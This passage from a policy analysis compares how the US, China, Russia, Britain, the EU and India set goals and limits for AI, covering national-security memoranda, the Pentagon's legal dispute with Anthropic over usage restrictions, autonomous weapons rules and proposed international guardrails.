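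Trump's order does not openly call for other countries to depend on the United States either. It mentions only dependence on adversaries' AI, which Trump wants to reduce. The National Security Strategy is more blunt in a passage on the Western Hemisphere, which calls for sole-source contracts for American companies, especially from the countries that depend most on the United States and over which it therefore has the most leverage. The passage is about agreements in general, not AI, but a government that sees dependence as leverage is unlikely to overlook it when American companies sell data centres abroad.

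Both governments want other countries to depend on them, but they differ in more than their means. How much a country depends on a supplier is determined by what the supplier can take away. Chips fall behind within a few years, so a country that builds its AI industry on American ones has to keep buying them, and the US government can block the next shipment if it objects to the country's customers. China can't withdraw an open model that someone has already downloaded, so it gains similar leverage only if the country also relies on Chinese cloud services, equipment or engineers.

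China does have other goods it can withhold, and it is evidently willing to restrict them despite its objection to unilateral coercive measures. In October 2025, it announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. The requirement closely resembled the American rule on foreign products. Beijing suspended it the next month as part of a truce with Washington.

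Third countries don't have to accept either government's account. Indonesia joined WAICO in July 2026 and has needed American licences for advanced chips since November. Washington cites smuggling as the reason, and no public evidence links the requirement to Indonesia's joining WAICO. The American export programme bars Chinese partners from its projects but doesn't forbid a country from running a separate project with China. An Indonesian company could still run a Chinese open model on licensed American chips, which is probably a better deal than either government intended to offer.

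## What limits do the governments set on their own use?

Biden published a list of things American security agencies could not do with AI. Trump withdrew it in June 2026 and replaced it with three broad prohibitions. He also took a much harder line against AI companies that set their own limits. China's government has promised restraint mainly in statements to other countries. In both countries, the people best placed to enforce the limits work for the government that set them.

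### Biden's forbidden uses

In section 4.2 of NSM-25, Biden named nine kinds of risk that security agencies had to watch for. Some were harms to people, such as injury, loss of privacy and discrimination. A system might also perform badly, leak its training data or be manipulated by an enemy. The remaining risks came from the agencies themselves. Their operators might misunderstand a system or trust it too much, and their records might not show how they had used it.

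That list forbade nothing. The prohibitions were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which came out at the same time as the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights
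- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer someone's emotions from personal data without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained supervision
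- make the final decision on someone's asylum claim or entry to the country
- circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI without a clear warning
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions

Two of these bans contained the word "unlawfully", so they mostly required agencies to obey existing law. The ban on tracking still let an agency follow a protester if it had any second reason to do so. The casualty rule was more practical. Before an air strike, military staff estimate how many civilians it might kill, and a commander may cancel the strike because of that estimate. A model could produce the estimate in seconds, but the framework required the Pentagon to test the model rigorously for that task first and to make trained people accountable for the result.

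The nuclear rule closely followed the wording of the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy and covered "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. AI could still help scan radar data for missiles, but it could not replace the officers who tell the president that an attack is under way.

The framework allowed agencies to use AI for other risky work, which it called "high impact", if they met certain conditions. These uses included identifying people in real time by their faces for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and releasing malicious software that could rewrite itself and spread without supervision. An agency that wanted a model to flag employees who might leak secrets, for example, would have to show that the model suited the job better than the alternatives, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent review where practicable,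 and train staff not to rely on it too heavily. The agency could not use the model unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these conditions for up to a year at a time if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to notify the national security adviser of each waiver within three days, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. No one could waive the outright bans. The conditions took effect after 180 days, in April 2025, so Trump's appointees were responsible for putting them into practice.

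### Trump's broader rules

Trump's rescission of NSM-25 and its associated guidance almost certainly ended the framework too. His own prohibitions take up one sentence of the White House text of NSPM-11, which bars security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

The ban on ideological bias is new, and the memorandum doesn't define the term. The surveillance ban mostly forbids what was already illegal. It doesn't cover lawful surveillance that many Americans would object to, such as an agency searching location records it has bought.

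Trump's public text has no counterpart to Biden's rules on emotions, biometrics, asylum decisions, casualty estimates, unlabelled AI analysis or nuclear weapons. Agencies aren't necessarily free to do everything those rules restricted. The laws of war still apply to air strikes, and Congress stated in the defence act of December 2024 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The AI governance policy due in September 2026 could also bring back some of the old rules. Trump told its drafters to keep it as consistent as possible with the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, which have their own category of high-impact uses.

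Trump requires agencies to assure that their AI is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. Robustness means performing well even outside the conditions the designers intended, as military equipment often must. Read strictly, the standard is demanding, because no developer can yet guarantee that a frontier model will pursue only the goals its users set. It would also be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days. But the word "designed" gives agencies some room, because a model designed to be steerable may turn out not to be.

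If something goes wrong, Trump holds commanders and agency heads responsible at every level of command. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon likewise places responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This stops officers from blaming the machine. But it applies mainly after the harm is done, and it is hard on an officer who had ten seconds to judge a recommendation that the model's developers couldn't explain.

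### Did the protections survive?

The privacy group EPIC objects that Trump removed a set of concrete steps without replacing them with a framework. It also notes that he refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights protect many non-citizens too. No memorandum can take away a green-card holder's constitutional rights, and Trump's reference to the Constitution isn't limited to citizens. But an analyst deciding whose records a model may read could easily take the narrower phrase as guidance.

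*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, includes separate, more favourable assessments by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks Trump requires both speed and safeguards. In Nguyen's view, the government is right to write testing and control into its contracts because it depends on models that it did not build and cannot replicate. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden than change, and points out that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain accountable for military AI.

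EPIC is right about what the text lost, and Horowitz is right that the principle of human accountability survived. But a general principle requires more trust than a list of banned acts, because an inspector can find out whether an agency ran an emotion detector but will struggle to prove that a program wasn't "consistent with" civil liberties. Horowitz doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and he argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances.

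### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

AI companies' contracts usually include a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with their models. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language can't forbid any use the law allows. The law allows a great deal because legislators wrote most of it before AI could search millions of people's records at once. Many of the limits on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policies that a defence secretary can rewrite.

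Anthropic refused to accept the clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

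In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

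Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside their military work. On 3 March he formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove its products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic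 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than leaving wartime technology decisions to the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could itself justify the label. One, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

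Anthropic won almost completely in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had taken two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. By then it had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude in military systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, leaving only its lack of trust in the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

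In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry for anyone planning an operation, and it explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor's purely civilian work with Anthropic would endanger the armed forces.

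The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought then that the judges would probably grant it, since the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.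 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### A rule for every supplier

While both cases were under way, Trump applied the Pentagon's position to suppliers across the security agencies. NSPM-11 tells the agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on.

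Under NSPM-11, a developer would need an official's permission to withdraw a model that troops were using. Soldiers have good reason to want this rule, because a crew could die if a supplier switched off its software in the middle of a battle. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model can normally withdraw it at once, but under this rule the faulty model could stay in use while the official decided.

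Trump also told agency heads to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors too. Officials can end a contract "for convenience", which normally means the government pays for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can cost it much more. An agency that still needs the company can grant an exception for up to a year, but its head must report this in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

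Companies must respect policies that include the bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance, so an agency could in theory drop a supplier for helping with either. But Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the contract rules to the Anthropic dispute, and Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. The memorandum sets a penalty for companies that defy its policies but does not set one for officials who defy them.

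### The missing rules on autonomous weapons

Biden's framework left the rules on weapons to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued this directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

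The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. An officer might exercise appropriate judgment by sending a drone into an area that should contain only enemy tanks and letting it choose among them. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon therefore overstated the directive's requirements when it told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop."

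Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December, the Pentagon had not announced a new version. It could have issued one without publishing it, but it published the 2023 version, so the 2023 rules are probably still in force.

People disagree about what the update should do. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of the danger of a rushed revision and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. That would close a large gap, because a system that recommends a thousand targets a day can shape a war without firing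 anything. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, since people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan, in an internal memorandum of 30 November, for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones it lists include nominating a commander and creating careers in robotics, but not finishing the directive.

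### What China has promised

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI. It wanted officials to anticipate risks to employment, privacy and social stability, and it planned a full set of laws and ethical norms by 2030. "Controllable" here probably means mainly that people can control the machine, but Chinese officials also use the word for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with. Trump's memorandum combines both concerns when it calls for controllable AI that no vendor can disable.

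China's main statement on military AI is a position paper for a United Nations weapons conference in December 2021. In it, China urged countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. China also called for weapons to remain under human control and comply with the laws of war. The paper presents these principles as advice for all countries and doesn't identify any weapon that China itself will give up.

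A Chinese working paper the following year narrowed the promise by defining an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways its makers didn't expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, and a drone swarm that can be switched off would not meet the definition. China could support a ban on these terms and still fast-track the unmanned forces in its latest five-year plan.

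### The nuclear understanding

China and the United States share one specific limit. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published this in their accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty, and did not define its terms or provide for inspections.

The understanding covers less than Biden's own nuclear rule did, because it refers only to the decision to use the weapons and not to the information behind that decision. It would still allow a leader to act on an AI system's false report of an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI might also improve such warnings by processing satellite and radar data faster, giving leaders more time to think. It also warns that countries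 may have no way of verifying that others keep humans in control. Software is much easier to hide or change than missiles, which inspectors can count.

Even so, the promise should be fairly easy to keep, because neither Trump nor Xi has shown any desire to hand his most important power to a machine.

### Who can enforce the limits?

| Limit | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
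| 2024 framework | agency AI and privacy officers, until June 2026 | the White House, which ended it |
| NSPM-11's bans on agencies | commanders, agency heads, the president | the president |
| NSPM-11's rules for suppliers | agencies, by ending contracts | the president |
| A company's usage policy | the company, by going to court or declining to renew | the company and its customer |
| Directive 3000.09 | senior Pentagon officials | the Pentagon |
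| China's 2017 principles | ministries and local authorities | the State Council |
| China's statements on military AI | the Party's military leadership | the Party |
| Nuclear understanding | each government over its own forces | either government |

Although nobody can enforce either president's rules in court, people can still sue under the Constitution or a statute, as Anthropic did. Anthropic knew what the government had done because the president had announced it on social media, but people usually don't know when the government has used a secret model to search their records. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

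Auditors can examine the Pentagon's AI projects more easily than courts can. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found in October 2026 that these projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. According to the same audit, the office overseeing this work was 70 per cent understaffed (Bureaucracy Times, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*, 2026). The auditors can embarrass the Pentagon, but they can't order it to stop a project.

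Nguyen wants Congress to write the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules into law, so that the executive no longer decides alone where the limits lie. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would also narrow what a contract for "any lawful use" permits, because fewer uses would be lawful.

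China's 2021 law on personal information limits some government surveillance. It allows cameras that identify people in public places only where public security requires them. The police largely decide what public security requires, and when a state body breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from a higher authority to correct the mistake. The armed forces answer to the Party, so no court or legislature in China can hold them to the promises its diplomats have made in Geneva.

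## What do other governments say they want from AI?

Russia, Britain, the European Union and India all want to be among the leaders in AI, but none of them has made dominance its goal. They worry more that a foreign government or company could cut off their access to AI. Their usual remedy is "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can keep running and developing without foreign permission. They disagree about how much of it has to be made domestically.

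### Russia after "the ruler of the world"

In a televised lesson in September 2017, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017). The rest of his answer sounds more like a warning, though people often quote this line as a statement of Russian ambition. GantNews, a local American news site, reported that he also said it would be better if nobody had a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its AI with the world, as it does with nuclear technology.

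Russia mostly shares nuclear technology by selling it. Turkey's first nuclear power station, for example, belongs to a subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company. If Russia shared AI on the same terms, recipients could be dependent on it for decades.

Putin approved a national AI strategy two years later, in a decree that also required yearly progress reports and federal funding. CSET's English translation, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), gives the aim as Russia entering "the group of world leaders" and becoming technologically independent. The strategy describes dominance as a goal of others, with a few leading participants in the world market trying to secure it by putting up barriers to everyone else.

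The strategy lists only civilian uses for AI. AI would predict equipment failures and automate repetitive work in factories, help doctors with diagnosis, and adapt school lessons to each pupil. National security is one of the strategy's overall goals, but it lists no weapons. It also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which none of the five American texts mentions. It describes AGI as a hard scientific problem whose solution could have both good and bad consequences.

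After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments cut off its supply of advanced chips. Putin revised the strategy in February 2024, with about 40 pages of changes. One addition attributes new difficulties partly to "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The government expected the revised strategy to add up to 11.2 trillion roubles to the economy, according to *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (Институт развития информационного общества, 2024). That is roughly 6 per cent of one year's output, or less than 1 per cent a year if spread over the period to 2030.

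Since then Putin has talked mostly about sovereignty. In April 2026 he called for Russian models that are competitive worldwide and as sovereign as possible, meaning that Russian companies should carry out the whole development cycle so that Russian engineers control all of a model's parameters (TASS, *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*). At the same meeting he said that only a country with its own language models can guarantee its security and defence (TASS, *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*).

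How the armed forces would use these models is not public. Putin discussed AI for national security and defence with his Security Council in December 2025, but Business Magazine's *Putin Discussed AI Development Measures with Security Council* (2025) reports his opening remarks to the defence minister and no decisions.

Russia's civilian plan is clearer. Russian models have few customers abroad, so Putin wants the state to create customers at home. He told the government and regional leaders to draw up a plan for using generative AI in all key industries by 2030, which he said would create "an entire market" for Russian products (Nuclear Engineering International). This might keep Russian developers in business, but a factory that has to buy a Russian model could end up with a worse one than its foreign competitors use.

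On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed an updated AI strategy running to 2036. He still spoke of holding leading positions, which he said would depend on people and autonomous systems working well together (Балакирев, 2026, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*). According to a headline in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, he also said that day that Russia must not end up in a position where others can cut it off from AI technology.

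### Britain wants to be a "maker"

Britain's main text is the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote at the request of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Its slogan is that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Clifford wanted British companies at the frontier so that the country would profit from AI and have some influence over its values and safety. In a foreword, Kyle warned that Britain risked falling behind American and Chinese advances in AI. Clifford called Britain a medium-sized country with little money to spare.

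Economic growth comes first in Clifford's plan. He wanted public services to try AI tools quickly and expand the ones that worked, starting with jobs such as reading chest scans and marking schoolwork. He said AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. That figure comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain, which is a reason for some caution.

Clifford proposed that Britain draw on three sources of computing power. The smallest, he expected, would be "sovereign" compute, which the public sector owns or allocates so that ministers can direct it to national priorities and keep critical services running if the market fails. Private companies would own the rest of the computing power in Britain, and friendly countries would provide some access to theirs.

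The UK government agreed to expand its sovereign computing at least twentyfold by 2030 and said this was critical for Britain to keep pace. But Clifford's plan assumes in a footnote that computing needs will quadruple every year, which is about a thousandfold over five years. At that rate, Britain's public computers would fall far behind the frontier even if the government met its target, though they could still be very useful to scientists.

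Clifford also proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in companies, offer them public data and help them recruit from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and a say in how companies govern frontier AI. He compared the approach to Japan's industrial policy in the 1960s. But one of the "local AI winners" he named was DeepMind, which is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014, so it answers to an American board and can be subject to American export law.

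The plan says little about spying or war. Clifford recommended working with the intelligence agencies on secure computing, and named "deep collaboration with the national security community" as one of Britain's attractions for AI companies. He also mentioned that police forces already use AI to detect threats.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 covers military uses and makes greater use of AI and autonomous systems an immediate priority for Britain's conventional forces. The main project is a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that would link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. For instance, a ship might detect a threat, and software would help a commander choose whether to respond with a drone, an aircraft or a cyberattack. The Pentagon wants something similar from Agent Network. Britain's aim is to deter Russia alongside NATO allies, and some of the aircraft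 in the web would be American-built F-35s, so the plan would not make Britain militarily independent of the United States.

British ministers have become more worried about dependence since then. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for a "decisive move" to back British technology companies and announced a plan for AI hardware, according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). Later, the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy. They had feared for years that Washington might do something like this.

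Advisers to Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026, wanted to move away from a "US-centric model" of AI. UnHerd (2026) asked where else they expected to go, given that the United States and China dominate the industry. Britain could spread its purchases among more suppliers and use open models, but it could not replace American chips within a few years.

### The European Union and India

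The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The Commission wants Europe to become a global leader in AI, and it treats the race as still open. Its most expensive proposal is a €20 billion investment in up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised a law to help at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

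The five gigafactories together would have about 500,000 chips. The United States has agreed to let Qatar, a country of about three million people, import up to 300,000.

The Commission's first uses for AI are economic. Only about one European company in seven used AI when the plan came out, so much of the plan is about getting the technology into industry, healthcare and public administration. A follow-up strategy in October 2025 encouraged public bodies to "buy European". But most of the chips in the gigafactories will have to be American designs, because no European company makes a competitive alternative. Europe is strong elsewhere in the supply chain, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

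Defence and intelligence are mostly outside the Commission's power. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and its AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Commission's March 2025 defence white paper did list AI among the gaps in military capability that members should fill. But a reader who wants to know what a European army would do with AI has to consult national documents, such as those from France or Germany.

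India's goal is the most domestic of the four. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years and the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". A 2018 government strategy had named farming, health, education, cities and transport as the first uses. The government is also paying for models that work well in Indian languages, because a farmer who speaks Marathi and cannot read English gains little from a model that works well only in English.

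Most of the mission's money goes towards removing practical obstacles. The government offers start-ups and researchers chips for less than a dollar an hour, and by late 2025 it had more than 38,000 of them. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large language model from scratch. Ministers describe this as technological sovereignty, though the vast majority of the chips are American designs.

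India has been pragmatic about China as well. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash. Yet in January 2025 its technology minister said India would host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers. Unlike an app that sends users' data to the company behind it, an open model can run on computers its developer has no access to.

The mission is civilian, and its public goals do not include superiority over China or Pakistan. India's defence ministry has had a separate AI council and project agency since 2019, and in 2022 it presented 75 military AI products, including surveillance tools and autonomous systems.

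### What makes AI "sovereign"?

These governments use the same word for different kinds of control. Putin wants control over how the model develops, from training to its final parameters. Clifford wanted a reserve of public computing and a stake in companies. The Commission stresses data centres in Europe, and India stresses models that Indian companies have trained for Indian languages.

A country whose hospitals use a foreign model over the internet could lose access at any time. Downloading an open model removes that risk, and training one at home also means the country doesn't have to wait for a foreign developer to release a new version, but both still require chips. Only a country that also made its own chips would need no foreign suppliers at any stage, and even the United States depends on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

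No country has complete sovereignty over AI, so the practical issue is how long a country could manage after losing a supplier. A government could measure that by switching off a foreign service for a day and seeing what broke. Most targets in these strategies are for chips, data centres and money, which are easier to count.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed a goal that has little to do with either winning or independence. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for governments to agree on:

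- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, which he said had "come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The leaders of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had just written to tell him that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also reported how much AI research already relies on AI. For example, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding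 shares (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

If the institute is right, no developer can currently guarantee the first guardrail. A strict agreement would therefore have to stop companies from building some systems until they could meet it, while under a loose one they would only be asked to do their best, which most say they already do. Burnham has not said which he wants. The announcement contains no penalties and names no country that has agreed to the compact. The institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

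Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham had raised the idea of a global agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker. The G20 is a sensible place to seek one because the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU are all members. But it works by consensus, and the Trump administration has rejected centralised international control of AI. Independent checks and incident reports might be acceptable if national bodies handled them.

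Two days after the announcement, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. That order suits a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. It also weakens Burnham's negotiating position, since he will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that Britain has not yet written into law.

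The compact serves British interests too. Clifford described the institute, under its earlier name, as a growing source of international influence, and Burnham is now offering its expertise to other countries. Britain may be able to help write the tests that American models have to pass, even though it cannot outspend America on data centres.

### Is independence replacing victory?

| Government | Stated goal | Uses it emphasises | Approach to foreign technology |
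|---|---|---|---|
| United States | dominance, a "decisive and enduring" advantage | frontier models for security staff, targeting, drones | spread American AI and restrict rivals |
| China | the main, or a main, world centre by 2030 | industry, public security, unmanned weapons | build its own and promote it abroad |
| Russia | a place among the world leaders | industry and public services; military uses mostly undisclosed | Russian models for all key industries |
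| Britain | "AI maker, not an AI taker" | growth, public services, a targeting network | some public computing, otherwise companies and allies |
| European Union | global leadership as an "AI continent" | industry, health, public administration | European data centres, largely with American chips |
| India | AI made in India that works for India | farming, health, education, Indian languages | Indian models on imported chips |

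Governments generally want to lead in AI, but only the United States declares dominance as a national goal. Even China's State Council doesn't use the word to describe its own aims. India has replaced the goal of winning with that of avoiding dependence, and Britain has largely done the same. Russia and the EU want both to win and to be independent, and they see independence partly as a way to catch up.

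This doesn't prove that the other governments are more modest by nature, because countries tend to choose goals they have some chance of reaching. Clifford still hoped that Britain would be "one of the biggest winners from AI". If Russia had the world's best models, it might well return to the idea in Putin's 2017 remark. Independence isn't always a harmless aim either, since a country that no longer needs foreign technology has less to lose from a quarrel with its suppliers.

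All six, however, fear dependence. China wants its own chips, and Trump has forbidden AI companies to switch off systems that American troops rely on. He wants protection against his suppliers, just as other governments want protection against the United States.

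## Do governments do what their documents say?

Governments have kept their AI promises most often when one department could act on its own authority, by issuing guidance, opening a programme or buying software. The United States has been slower when it also needed builders, Congress or foreign governments. It has kept its promises to move quickly more fully than its promises to test carefully. Trump has also partly reversed one of the Action Plan's main aims abroad, to keep advanced chips from China. China publishes too little for a similar count, though its army's purchases broadly fit its stated aims.

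### Why a strategy might predict conduct, or fail to

A strategy can influence officials' decisions without binding them. For example, if colleagues object to an Energy Department manager's plan to lease federal land for a data centre, the manager can point to a supporting sentence in a strategy that three presidential advisers signed. A budget officer can use the same sentence to decide which funding request to cut last.

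Legislators and outsiders also use these documents. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a January hearing with Michael Kratsios, matches recommendations to the agencies responsible and to bills that would make some of the recommendations law. Georgetown's CSET keeps a public tracker of who must act on each provision, which makes it a little harder for an agency to overlook a provision.

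A government may publish a strategy mainly to impress a rival or please voters. Lobbyists also shape these documents. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before it published the Action Plan, and if a recommendation was added to satisfy an industry, perhaps no official wants to carry it out. A new president can also cancel a predecessor's strategy, as Trump did with NSM-25. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether governments do what they said they would, because it hides kept promises as well as broken ones.

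A strategy may predict a government's actions perfectly without having caused them, since governments often write down what they are already doing. The Energy Department identified 16 possible data-centre sites in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan recommended using federal land. In June, the Commerce Secretary told the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate foreign models. An audit that credits the plan with these decisions overstates its influence.

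### The Action Plan after thirteen months

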